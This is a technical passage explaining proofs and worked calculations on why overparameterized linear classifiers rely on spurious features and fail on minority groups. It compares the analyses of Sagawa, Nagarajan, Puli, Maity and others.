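$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. Sagawa and colleagues prove it by building one. They set $w_{\text{spu}} = 1.3125$ and give no noise weight to the majority. With so little noise, $x_{\text{spu}}$ is within 0.2 of $a$ for every training example, so each majority example gets a score of at least $0.8 \times 1.3125 = 1.05$.

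The same weight lowers minority scores to as low as $-1.2 \times 1.3125 = -1.575$. Each minority example then needs about 2.6 from its own noise to reach 1, so the construction sets $\alpha^{(i)} = 2.61\,y^{(i)}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The squared norm is about $1.7 + 6.8\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which grows with the number of minority examples and doesn't depend on the number of majority examples.

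Now suppose the classifier ignores the spurious feature. Proposition 2 states that *every* such separator satisfies

$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

for some constant $\gamma_3 > 0$. To escape memorization, an example must get a score of at least $1 - \gamma^2$ from the core feature, and that is impossible with a positive $w_{\text{core}}$ if $x_{\text{core}}$ has the wrong sign. The noise flips the sign with probability $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{\text{core}})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ this is 15.9%. No choice of $w_{\text{core}}$ gets around it, since a larger weight only pushes the wrong-signed examples further into the wrong. At least that constant share of all $n$ examples has to be memorized, and the norm grows with $n$.

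With the threshold at 0.9, the lower bound for the core feature is about $0.13\,n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, and the upper bound for the spurious feature is about $6.8\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. These bounds guarantee that using the spurious feature takes a smaller norm only when the minority is below about 2% of the data. Both bounds are loose, and the minority fraction at which the two norms are equal is much higher.

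### Theorem 1

For a sufficiently large $N$, and with high probability over the draw of the training data, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier has

$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(\hat{w}^{\text{mm}}) \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

That is worse than guessing. The result holds when the data meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| $p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ | Makes the minority cheap to memorize |
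| $n_{\text{min}} \ge 100$ | Makes the training set large enough for its proportions to match the expected ones |
| $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$ | Gives the core feature the wrong sign in at least 15.9% of examples |
| $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le \frac{1}{16 \log(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}$ | Keeps the spurious feature within 0.2 of its mean across the training set |
| $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$ | Keeps memorization expensive compared with using a real feature |

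A longer noise vector makes its example easier to memorize, because less weight along it produces the same change in score. This explains the last condition, which may seem backward to a reader who expects more noise to be worse. If the noise vectors were long enough, the model could memorize the whole training set using weights with a smaller norm than a weight of 1 on either real feature.

Together, the first two conditions are very restrictive. The minority must have at least 100 examples but make up at most one example in 2,001, so there must be at least 200,000 majority examples. With exactly 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$ can be at most about 0.0037, so the spurious-core information ratio must be at least about 270, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ can be at most about 0.56. Waterbirds and CelebA are far less imbalanced than this.

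The second half of the theorem is about the small model. With $N = 0$, $p_{\text{maj}} = 1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0$, reweighted logistic regression has

$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(\hat{w}^{\text{rw}}) < \frac{1}{4}$$

as both $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ go to infinity. After reweighting, the spurious attribute agrees with the label exactly as often as it disagrees, and so carries no information about it. Sagawa and colleagues show that the weights minimizing the expected loss are $w_{\text{core}} = 2/\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$. A classifier with those weights makes mistakes only where the core feature has the wrong sign, which is 15.9% of the time in every group. The variance of the estimated weights grows as the minority shrinks, because a few heavily weighted examples then dominate the loss, but it still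 vanishes with enough data.

One half of the theorem fixes the training set and makes $N$ very large, while the other fixes $N$ at zero and makes the training set very large, so together they are not a sweep over model size. The theorem does not cover the sizes in between, and only the simulations show that error rises across them. The comparison also depends on training the small model with reweighting, since under ERM it could rely on the spurious feature too.

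### Separators that use both features

Propositions 1 and 2 compare classifiers that each ignore one of the real features. The minimum-norm separator will usually use both, so the full proof has to rule out a classifier that combines them, has a small norm, and is accurate on the minority.

Sagawa and colleagues begin by limiting how much of the majority the minimum-norm separator can memorize. Its squared norm can't exceed that of the spurious-only separator they built, about $1.7 + 6.8\,n_{\text{min}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Each memorized majority example uses up at least $0.81/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ of this. If $\delta$ is the fraction of majority examples that the separator memorizes, then

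$$\delta \lesssim \frac{6.8}{0.81} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{min}}}{n_{\text{maj}}} \le \frac{8.4}{2000} \approx 0.4\%,$$

plus some very small terms. The proof rounds this up to 1 in 200.

The two real features must therefore bring nearly every majority example to a positive score by themselves. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the score they produce:

$$S = \sqrt{w_{\text{core}}^2 \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

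In the majority groups, the average score in the direction of the label is $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}$. Only about 0.6% of these scores can be negative (the 1 in 200 plus an allowance for sampling error), so the average must be at least $2.5\,S$. The core feature can contribute at most $1\,S$, because $\sigma_{\text{core}} \ge 1$ means its noise is at least as large as its signal. The spurious feature must therefore contribute at least $1.5\,S$. In the minority groups, this contribution changes sign, so the average is at most $1\,S - 1.5\,S = -0.5\,S$. A normally distributed score with an average of $-0.5\,S$ is negative about 69% of the time, and each negative score is a mistake.

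Proposition 3 puts the same trade-off in symbols. Leaving out small constants, it gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}) \ge -\frac{2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}}.$$

The weight $w_{\text{spu}}$ no longer appears in the inequality because increasing it lowers the memorized share of the majority and raises the minority error by matching amounts. The inequality therefore holds for every mixture. If $\delta$ is tiny, its term is a large negative number, so the error must be high to compensate. With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.006$, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{Err}_{\text{wg}})$ must be at least 0.51, which puts the error at about 0.69 or higher, above the theorem's two-thirds.

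The argument also shows why the core feature has to be noisy. As $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ shrinks, the right-hand side decreases without bound, and the inequality no longer guarantees any error.

### What the classifier minimizes

In their proof sketches, Sagawa and colleagues treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, each with squared length $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Extending this simplification one step further gives a formula for the quantity that the overparameterized classifier minimizes.

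Write $m_i$ for the margin that example $i$ gets from the two real features alone:

$$m_i = y_i\,(w_{\text{core}}\, x_{\text{core}}^{(i)} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x_{\text{spu}}^{(i)}).$$

To be a separator, the classifier needs $m_i + y_i\,\alpha^{(i)} \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \ge 1$ for every example. If $m_i$ is already 1 or more, the cheapest choice is $\alpha^{(i)} = 0$. Otherwise the noise has to make up the shortfall exactly, with $y_i\,\alpha^{(i)} = (1 - m_i)/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. This adds $(\alpha^{(i)})^2 \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = (1 - m_i)^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. Training therefore picks the $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ that minimize

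$$w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - m_i)^2.$$

This objective is standard. A *soft-margin* classifier lets some examples fall short of the required margin but adds a penalty for each, while a *hard-margin* classifier requires every example to meet the margin. The two are equivalent when the penalty is the square of the shortfall. *Guarded Block Transfers for Polytope Distance* (2026) converts a soft-margin problem with penalty rate $C$ into a hard-margin problem by giving each example its own extra coordinate of length $1/\sqrt{C}$. *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (2020) uses the same method to extend a guarantee about hard-margin classifiers to soft-margin ones. In the explicit-memorization model, each example's noise vector serves as its extra coordinate, and $C = 1/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

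So a model with a huge number of noise features, which makes no training errors, gives the two real features the same weights as a two-feature model that may fit some examples imperfectly, with a penalty for doing so. Training the large model therefore still determines which examples the real features fit, even though the model as a whole fits all of them.

The formula also makes the hypothesis more precise. The classifier keeps the *total squared shortfall* low, and the number of memorized examples is a proxy for it. Four examples that each fall short by 0.5 add as much to this total as one that falls short by 1, and an example that falls short by 2 adds four times as much. The penalty and the count also differ in the textbook account of soft margins. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual penalty on shortfalls as a proxy for minimizing the number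 of points on the wrong side of the boundary.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are calculated from the formula above, not taken from the papers. They are averages over random training sets, so the figures for any particular set would differ slightly. The example uses $n = 1000$, $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}} = 0$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$, and starts with 50 minority examples.

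A classifier that uses only the spurious feature gives each majority example a margin of $w_{\text{spu}}$ and each minority example a margin of $-w_{\text{spu}}$. Its cost is

$$w_{\text{spu}}^2 + 950\,(1 - w_{\text{spu}})^2 + 50\,(1 + w_{\text{spu}})^2,$$

which is lowest at $w_{\text{spu}} \approx 0.90$, where it is about 191. Nearly all of this, about 180, comes from the 50 minority examples.

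For a classifier that uses only the core feature, the margin is $w_{\text{core}}(1 + z)$, where $z$ is standard normal. The cost has a minimum of about 463 at $w_{\text{core}} \approx 0.67$. The cost doesn't depend on the size of the minority, because the core feature works equally well in all groups.

The trained classifier can combine the two, and the best combination has a smaller norm than either alone. The table counts an example as memorized when its shortfall is at least 0.9, to match the threshold in the proof.

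| Minority examples | Features used | $w_{\text{core}}$ | $w_{\text{spu}}$ | Cost | Memorized examples | Minority test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Spurious only | 0 | 0.90 | 191 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | Core only | 0.67 | 0 | 463 | 197 | 16% |
| 50 | Both (the trained classifier) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 138 | 47 | 79% |
| 150 | Spurious only | 0 | 0.70 | 510 | 150 | 100% |
| 150 | Core only | 0.67 | 0 | 463 | 197 | 16% |
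| 150 | Both (the trained classifier) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 290 | 114 | 47% |
| 500 | Both (the trained classifier) | 0.67 | 0 | 463 | 197 | 16% |

With 50 minority examples, the trained classifier gets 79% of minority test examples wrong, but only about 0.2% of majority ones. Its average error, with groups in the same proportions as in training, is about 4%, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses only the core feature. As in the image experiments, using the spurious feature makes the classifier much better on average but much worse on the minority. With balanced groups, $w_{\text{spu}}$ is zero by symmetry, and the minority error drops to 16%, the lowest possible from the core feature.

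In the rows for 150 minority examples, the classifier that uses only the spurious feature memorizes fewer examples than the one that uses only the core feature (150 against about 197), but its cost is higher (about 510 against 463). Each minority example falls short by 1.70 when the classifier uses only the spurious feature, because that feature pushes it toward the wrong label, and this adds $1.70^2 \approx 2.9$ to the cost. The examples that the core-only classifier memorizes mostly fall short by less and add about 1.7 each. Another 490 or so examples fall short by less than 0.9 and together add only about 120.

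Comparing only these two classifiers, a rule based on the count would predict the spurious feature until the minority reached almost 20% of the data. By cost the switch comes much earlier. The spurious-only cost is very nearly

$$\frac{4\, n_{\text{maj}}\, n_{\text{min}}}{n\, \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

and it equals the core-only cost when the minority is about 13% of the data. The trained classifier doesn't jump from one feature to the other at that point, but its minority error does pass through 50% at about the same minority share. The simpler rule of comparing $1 - p_{\text{maj}}$ with the share $q$ of examples that the core feature gets wrong puts the switch at 16%. As a rough guide it does fairly well here.

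The trained classifier memorizes more examples than the minimum possible. If only the number of memorized examples mattered, the weights could be arbitrarily large, and the best mixture would be the one with the fewest training mistakes. With 50 minority examples, that mixture would leave about 40 examples to memorize instead of 47 and would get 68% of minority test examples wrong instead of 79%. In this case, the trained classifier relies somewhat more on the spurious feature than it would if training strictly minimized the number of memorized examples.

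### Beyond the theorem's conditions

The example is far from meeting the conditions of Theorem 1. Its minority share is 100 times the permitted maximum, it has 50 minority examples where the theorem needs 100, and with 950 majority examples $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ would have to be below 0.003. The model still does worse than chance on the minority, and this continues up to a minority share of about 13%, more than 250 times the theorem's limit. The theorem's extreme conditions therefore seem to come from loose bounds in the proof, not from the effect occurring only in extreme data.

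For the synthetic data's default setting of 3,000 examples and a 10% minority share, the squared-shortfall formula gives weights of about 0.56 and 0.68 and a minority error of about 58%. This calculation treats the spurious feature as noiseless, which makes little difference. In the simulations, the largest models leveled off at a minority error of around 55%, close to the formula's result, which supports the explanation that they relied on both kinds of feature at once.

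This calculation does not extend the proof. The formula assumes exactly perpendicular noise, which real data only approximate, and the calculation does not show that the result holds with high probability, as the theorem does. It also describes the end point of training, which gradient descent approaches very slowly. Most importantly for deep networks, the model is given its core and spurious features instead of learning them, and every example is about equally easy to memorize. In a network that learns its own features, some exceptions might be much easier to memorize than others, which could change how hard it is to memorize them all.

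Theorem 1 can't show whether the bias concerns the number of memorized examples or their total shortfall. Both measures strongly favor the spurious feature, because the minority is only 1 in 2,001 examples and the core feature is wrong at least 15.9% of the time.

Bayat and colleagues study a closely related model under very different conditions. They prove that as the training set grows, with noise features present, the classifier's prediction on a new example matches the spurious attribute with probability approaching 1. The majority fraction only has to exceed 0.501, but they assume that the spurious feature is much larger in scale than the core feature, so that a small weight on it has a large effect on the score.

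Scale also matters in a simulation in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of data with 1,000 training examples and a majority fraction of 0.9. The simulation multiplies the spurious feature by five and gives both real features so little noise that the core feature almost never has the wrong sign. Counting exceptions would therefore strongly favor the core feature, since using it leaves almost no examples to memorize, while using the spurious feature leaves about 100 minority examples. Ordinary logistic regression nevertheless relied heavily on the spurious feature and did badly on the minority when there were many noise features. The squared-shortfall formula allows this result, because a feature five times as large needs only a fifth of the weight, which adds a twenty-fifth as much to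 the squared norm. The noise vectors are also long, with a squared length of about 400, so memorizing adds little to the squared norm and the weights on the real features make up a substantial part of the total.

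## Other linear analyses: noise, model size and margins

Theorem 1 assumes a noisy core feature, far more noise weights than training examples, and training that ends at the max-margin classifier. Other researchers have dropped one or more of these assumptions and found that a linear model often still fails on the minority, though not always for the same reason.

### Tasks where the core feature is never wrong

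Nagarajan and colleagues object that a noisy core feature makes failure too easy to explain, because the spurious feature then carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Even the best classifier for the training distribution therefore uses both. As the noise shrinks to zero, that classifier stops using the spurious feature, but trained networks may still rely on it.

To find out why, the researchers study tasks that meet five constraints, each of which rules out a simpler cause of failure.

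| Constraint | Cause of failure it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| The core features determine the label | The spurious feature supplies information that the core features lack |
| The core features have the same distribution in training and at test time | The test animals are harder to recognize, for example because something hides part of them |
| Given the label, the spurious feature is independent of the core features | Shape and background have an exact relation in training that breaks at test time |
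| In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, $B$ and $-B$ | Many weak spurious features add up to one that fits every training example |
| The input lists the core and spurious features separately | The model can't use the core features without also picking up the spurious one |

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, shows why the last constraint matters. The researchers added a line to one color channel of every image, whatever its class. Changing the line's brightness at test time lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27%. When they erased the photograph from that channel and left only the line, changing the brightness did not lower its accuracy.

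The simplest task that meets all five constraints has a core feature equal to the label $y$ and a spurious feature equal to $By$ or $-By$. The training data then consist of four distinct points, however many copies there are of each. To give every point a score of at least 1, a linear classifier needs

$$w_{\text{core}} + B\,w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{core}} - B\,w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1.$$

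Any weight on the spurious feature helps satisfy one condition but makes the other harder to satisfy, so $w_{\text{core}}$ has to rise above 1 to compensate. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the spurious feature no weight even if 99% of the examples are in the majority, because extra copies of a point don't affect the margin. The classifier doesn't fail on these four points, although they look like an accurate small version of the cows and camels task.

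### The geometric skew

The four points leave out the variation among real animals. Some cows are harder to recognize than others, and a larger set of photographs is likely to contain harder ones. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needed a larger norm when they trained it on more images. They trained it to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, and turned each image into 50,000 random ReLU features, which made the model much larger than any of their training sets (up to 6,400 images). They found the same pattern with two classes of CIFAR-10. They take this growth as an observed fact and suspect that the rare, hard examples in larger sets cause it.

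Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the smallest norm that fits the whole training set using only the core features, and let $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ be the smallest norm that fits only the minority in this way. Because the minority is much smaller, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is well below $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. The gap between them is the *geometric skew*. It gives the classifier a cheap alternative to fitting everything with the core features: it can put weight on the spurious feature to fit the majority, and use the core features mainly to fit the minority. For any task that meets the five constraints with $B = 1$, the informal version of their theorem states that

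$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

If $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is 4% of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, then $w_{\text{spu}}$ is at least 0.6. Flipping the sign of the spurious feature can then lower a score by 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 into −0.2 and a correct prediction into a mistake. If the ratio of the norms is 0.8, $w_{\text{spu}}$ is at most 0.25. For ratios between 0.25 and 0.5, the bounds barely constrain $w_{\text{spu}}$. The full theorem also has extra terms, which are small only if the spurious feature has a large enough scale or fitting the data with the core features requires large enough weights.

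To test the effect on MNIST, the researchers added a spurious feature with a value of 100 or −100, a magnitude about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector. They raised the majority fraction in training from 50% to 100% and tested on digits where the spurious feature always disagreed with the label. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the majority fraction rose, even though the core features alone could separate the training data perfectly.

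This result is closer to the 2020 proof than the objection suggests. That proof compares a norm that grows with $n_{\text{min}}$ to one that grows with $n$, which are the two sides of a geometric skew. On MNIST, if one modest set of weights captured the shapes of all the digits, adding more images would eventually stop raising the norm. The norm kept rising, so the classifier was probably using some of its weight to fit individual images or small clusters of odd ones. Nagarajan and colleagues did not measure memorization, so we can't tell which of the two it was fitting.

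The same reasoning partly explains why training might pass over a core feature that fully determines the label. Fitting every example with that feature can still require large weights. A prediction of what training will choose should therefore use the share $q$ of examples that a classifier with small weights gets wrong when it relies on the core feature, even if the best classifier built from that feature would get fewer wrong.

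The evidence from deep networks is by analogy. Networks have no standard margin, so the researchers measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of training images under plain gradient training with a fixed step size, but leveled off under Adam with a decreasing step size. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with colored lines that matched the class in half of the training images. Its accuracy dropped by at least 10% when the correlation changed at test time.

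### The statistical skew

The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature in the four-point task, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the case $B = 1$ exactly for the exponential loss, $e^{-u}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. With a majority fraction $p$ and infinitely small steps, the weights after training time $t$ satisfy

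$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

The left-hand sides are the scores of the majority and minority examples. The majority's score rises faster at first because those examples make up more of the loss. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that $w_{\text{spu}}$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Its share of the total shrinks only because $w_{\text{core}}$ keeps growing, roughly as $\ln t$.

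With $p = 0.9$, $w_{\text{spu}}$ levels off at about 1.1. It falls from 17% of $w_{\text{core}}$ at $t = 10^3$ to 8% at $t = 10^6$ and 4% at $t = 10^{12}$. The researchers call this delay the *statistical skew*. They prove that the same $1/\ln t$ rate holds for every task that meets their constraints and has no geometric skew, with a larger constant when the spurious correlation is stronger.

In the four-point task this causes no errors, because $w_{\text{core}}$ is always larger than $w_{\text{spu}}$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the classifier would start making mistakes only if the spurious feature became about six times larger at test time.

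To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then repeated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by 10 to 1. Repeating images adds no new points, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10.

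The two sets contain the same distinct exceptions, so a bias toward memorizing fewer distinct examples can't explain the difference. The statistical skew alone can't explain the main 2020 results, because those models used reweighting. In the four-point task, reweighting has the same effect as setting $p = 0.5$, which keeps $w_{\text{spu}}$ at zero throughout training. The harm to large reweighted models has to come from something that reweighting doesn't remove, such as the geometric skew.

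### Failure with fewer weights than examples

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that overparameterization isn't needed, and that the preference for large margins is enough to make a model rely on a spurious feature. In their data, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the spurious attribute $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The input is

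$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2}).$$

The core feature is the label, with no noise. The number $B > 1$ scales up the spurious feature, so gradient descent learns it faster. The block $\delta$ is irrelevant noise.

They trained a linear model with $d = 300$ weights on 1,000 examples, with $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. At test time they set $\rho = 0.1$, so the spurious feature usually disagreed with the label. The model reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It correctly classified about 90% of majority test examples and 30% of minority ones. A single weight on the core feature would have classified every example correctly.

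Their Theorem 1 concerns the max-margin classifier for a training set of $n$ examples, of which $k$ are in the minority. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, whenever

$$n > N_0, \qquad 0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}},$$

the classifier has $B\,w_{\text{spu}} > w_{\text{core}}$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. The two real features together then push minority examples toward the wrong label, so minority test accuracy is at most 50%.

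The proof builds a classifier that uses the spurious feature for the majority and noise for the minority. Its noise weights are

$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{minority}} y_i\,\delta_i.$$

Each minority example's score rises by about $\gamma d$ because of its own noise vector. For a majority example, the same weights add a random disturbance with a typical size of $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. Raising the minority scores by a fixed amount requires $\gamma$ to be proportional to $1/d$, which makes the disturbance proportional to $\sqrt{k/d}$. The largest of $n$ such disturbances exceeds the typical one by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$. The condition on $d$ therefore keeps even the largest disturbance small enough for the majority to remain correctly classified. A large $B$ lets the model use the spurious feature with very little weight norm.

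None of these conditions requires more weights than examples. Corollary 1 shows this by setting $d = \tau n$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The classifier still relies more on the spurious feature if the minority is smaller than both $n/10$ and $\tau n/(C_1 \log 3n)$.

However, the run with 300 weights may not illustrate the theorem well, because its minority of about 100 examples is probably too large. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of 1. One that uses only the spurious feature must raise each minority score from about −1 to 1 through noise. The average of the minority's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, has a squared length of about $298/100 \approx 3$, so this takes noise weights with a squared norm of at least $2^2/3 \approx 1.3$. By this rough calculation, the max-margin classifier should favor the core feature here. The failure may be mostly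 due to slow convergence, which would make the run an example of statistical skew, enlarged by the tenfold scale of the spurious feature. The theorem doesn't depend on this run, and it applies when the minority is small enough relative to $d$.

Puli and colleagues' result bears more on the number of parameters than on memorization, although they present it as evidence against the role of overparameterization. Their max-margin classifier fits the minority much as the one in the 2020 proof does. For each minority training example, noise contributes more to the score than the two real features combined, and the fit doesn't carry over to new examples. The model needs only enough noise dimensions to memorize the $k$ examples that the spurious feature misclassifies, not all $n$.

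The two papers also define "overparameterized" differently. Under the 2020 definition, any linear model that includes this perfect core feature is overparameterized, because it can reach zero training error even with fewer weights than examples. The hypothesis about zero-training-error solutions therefore still applies to this model.

Theorem 1 is a stronger result about test errors than the theorem on geometric skew. Puli and colleagues point out that a positive weight on the spurious feature need not cause mistakes, and give an example where such a classifier has 100% test accuracy. Their theorem guarantees accuracy no better than chance on the minority, but it assumes a spurious feature of much larger scale.

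### Uniform margins

A minimum-norm separator must give every training example a score of at least 1, but it may give some examples far higher scores. Puli and colleagues trace the reliance on spurious features to this freedom, because a model that uses such a feature scores the majority higher than the minority. They consider classifiers that instead give every training example the same score $b$. They show in Theorem 2 that, with fewer weights than examples, the only such linear classifier has $w_{\text{core}} = b$ and all other weights zero.

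This is because equal scores impose $n$ equations on $d$ unknown weights. With random noise features and $n > d$, the only weights that satisfy all the equations are those that use just the core feature. When there are more weights than examples, many classifiers give equal scores, including some that use the spurious feature and noise, and the theorem no longer determines which one training finds.

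To encourage equal scores in practice, the researchers designed *margin-control* losses, which start to rise again once an example's score is too high. They tested four:

- **σ-damp** multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the score grows, then applies the logistic loss. With a chosen constant $T$, the loss is lowest at a score of about $1.28\,T$.
- **σ-stitch** uses the ordinary logistic loss up to a threshold and its mirror image beyond it.
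- **marg-log** adds a penalty of $\lambda \log(1 + |f(x)|^2)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output.
- **Spectral decoupling**, which other researchers had proposed earlier for a different reason, adds $\lambda |f(x)|^2$.

They compared these losses with ERM and two methods that train in two stages. Just Train Twice uses a first model to guess which examples are in the minority, then gives those more weight in a second round. Correct-n-Contrast makes a similar guess, then trains a second model to represent examples with the same label alike, even when they seem to belong to different groups. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two runs. In the first three rows, the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In the last three, they used only class labels.

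| Dataset | Group labels for validation | ERM | Just Train Twice | Correct-n-Contrast | Margin control, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.1% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 53.3% | 67.8% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 74.5–78.7% |
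| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 53.4% | 61.4% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM in every row, and without group labels they also beat both two-stage methods. Each setting had only two runs, and the ERM result for CelebA in the first row varied by more than 9 points, but the pattern holds for both images and text.

It is harder to say why the losses work. All the models also used a penalty on large weights, and the researchers stopped training at the point with the best validation results. The best ERM model on CelebA came from the 13th pass through the data, when its training and test losses were both around 0.4, so it had not fit its training set closely. It did more than 20 points better than an ERM model with a smaller step size and weight penalty. The researchers suggest that a large step size and penalty limit the margins much as their losses do. The large step size and penalty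 could equally have limited memorization, which the experiments did not measure.

### Squared loss and groups that follow different rules

The squared loss, $(f(x) - y)^2$, also discourages very large scores, because it penalizes predictions that are too high as well as those that are too low. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyzed a regression model with this loss and concluded that overparameterization generally helps the minority or does not harm it.

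Their model has one majority group and one minority group, whose inputs $x$ come from the same distribution. The groups differ in how the output depends on the input:

$$y = \beta_1^\top x + \varepsilon \;\text{ (majority)}, \qquad y = \beta_0^\top x + \varepsilon \;\text{ (minority)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The researchers fit a linear regression on $N$ random features. When $N$ is larger than the number of examples $n$, they take the minimum-norm solution among those that fit the data exactly. They measure the minority's average squared error as $N$, $n$ and the input dimension all grow in fixed proportion. With $\Delta = \beta_1 - \beta_0$ for the difference between the groups, Theorem 3.9 gives the limit as

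$$\|\beta_0\|^2\,\mathcal{B}^\star + \|\Delta\|^2\,\mathcal{M}_1^\star + (\beta_0^\top \Delta)\,\mathcal{M}_2^\star + \tau^2\,\mathcal{V}^\star.$$

The first term is the error in learning the minority's own rule, the next two come from pooling the minority with a group that follows a different rule, and the last comes from noise. The starred quantities have exact formulas in terms of the model size, the amount of data, the activation function and, for the two middle terms, the majority fraction. The formulas are too complicated to read a trend from, so the researchers plotted them. Once the model was large enough to fit the data exactly, the minority's error fell or stayed level as $N$ grew, for every majority fraction and every angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ plotted. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size usually reduced the error further, except when the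 two rules were very similar and the model was large.

One reason for the different conclusion is that this model has no spurious or core feature. The groups have identical inputs, so nothing in $x$ indicates which group an example belongs to, and no single rule is right for both groups. In the 2020 model, one rule works for every group, and training can favor either that rule or a misleading one. The regression analysis therefore covers a conflict between groups, but not the choice between features that the memorization hypothesis is meant to explain.

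The error measure also matters, because a change to a model can greatly reduce its squared error without improving its classification accuracy. Suppose the minority follows the opposite rule from the majority, $\beta_0 = -\beta_1$, and a model predicts $c\,\beta_1^\top x$ for some positive $c$. Its squared error on the minority is proportional to $(1 + c)^2$. Shrinking $c$ from 1 to 0.2 cuts this factor from 4 to 1.44, but every minority prediction still has the wrong sign, so classification by sign would be wrong on the whole minority before and after.

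Maity and colleagues report a difference of this kind in a classification version of their model, where overparameterization helps the minority group when the angle between the groups' coefficients is acute and harms it when the angle is obtuse. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of adjusting signal and noise separately in classification, and leave the rest unexplained.

The comparison with the 2020 experiments is also indirect because Maity and colleagues study the effect of enlarging models that can already fit the data. Sagawa and colleagues found harm by comparing such models with smaller ones that could not. Error can fall throughout the overparameterized range and still end above its lowest point in the underparameterized range.

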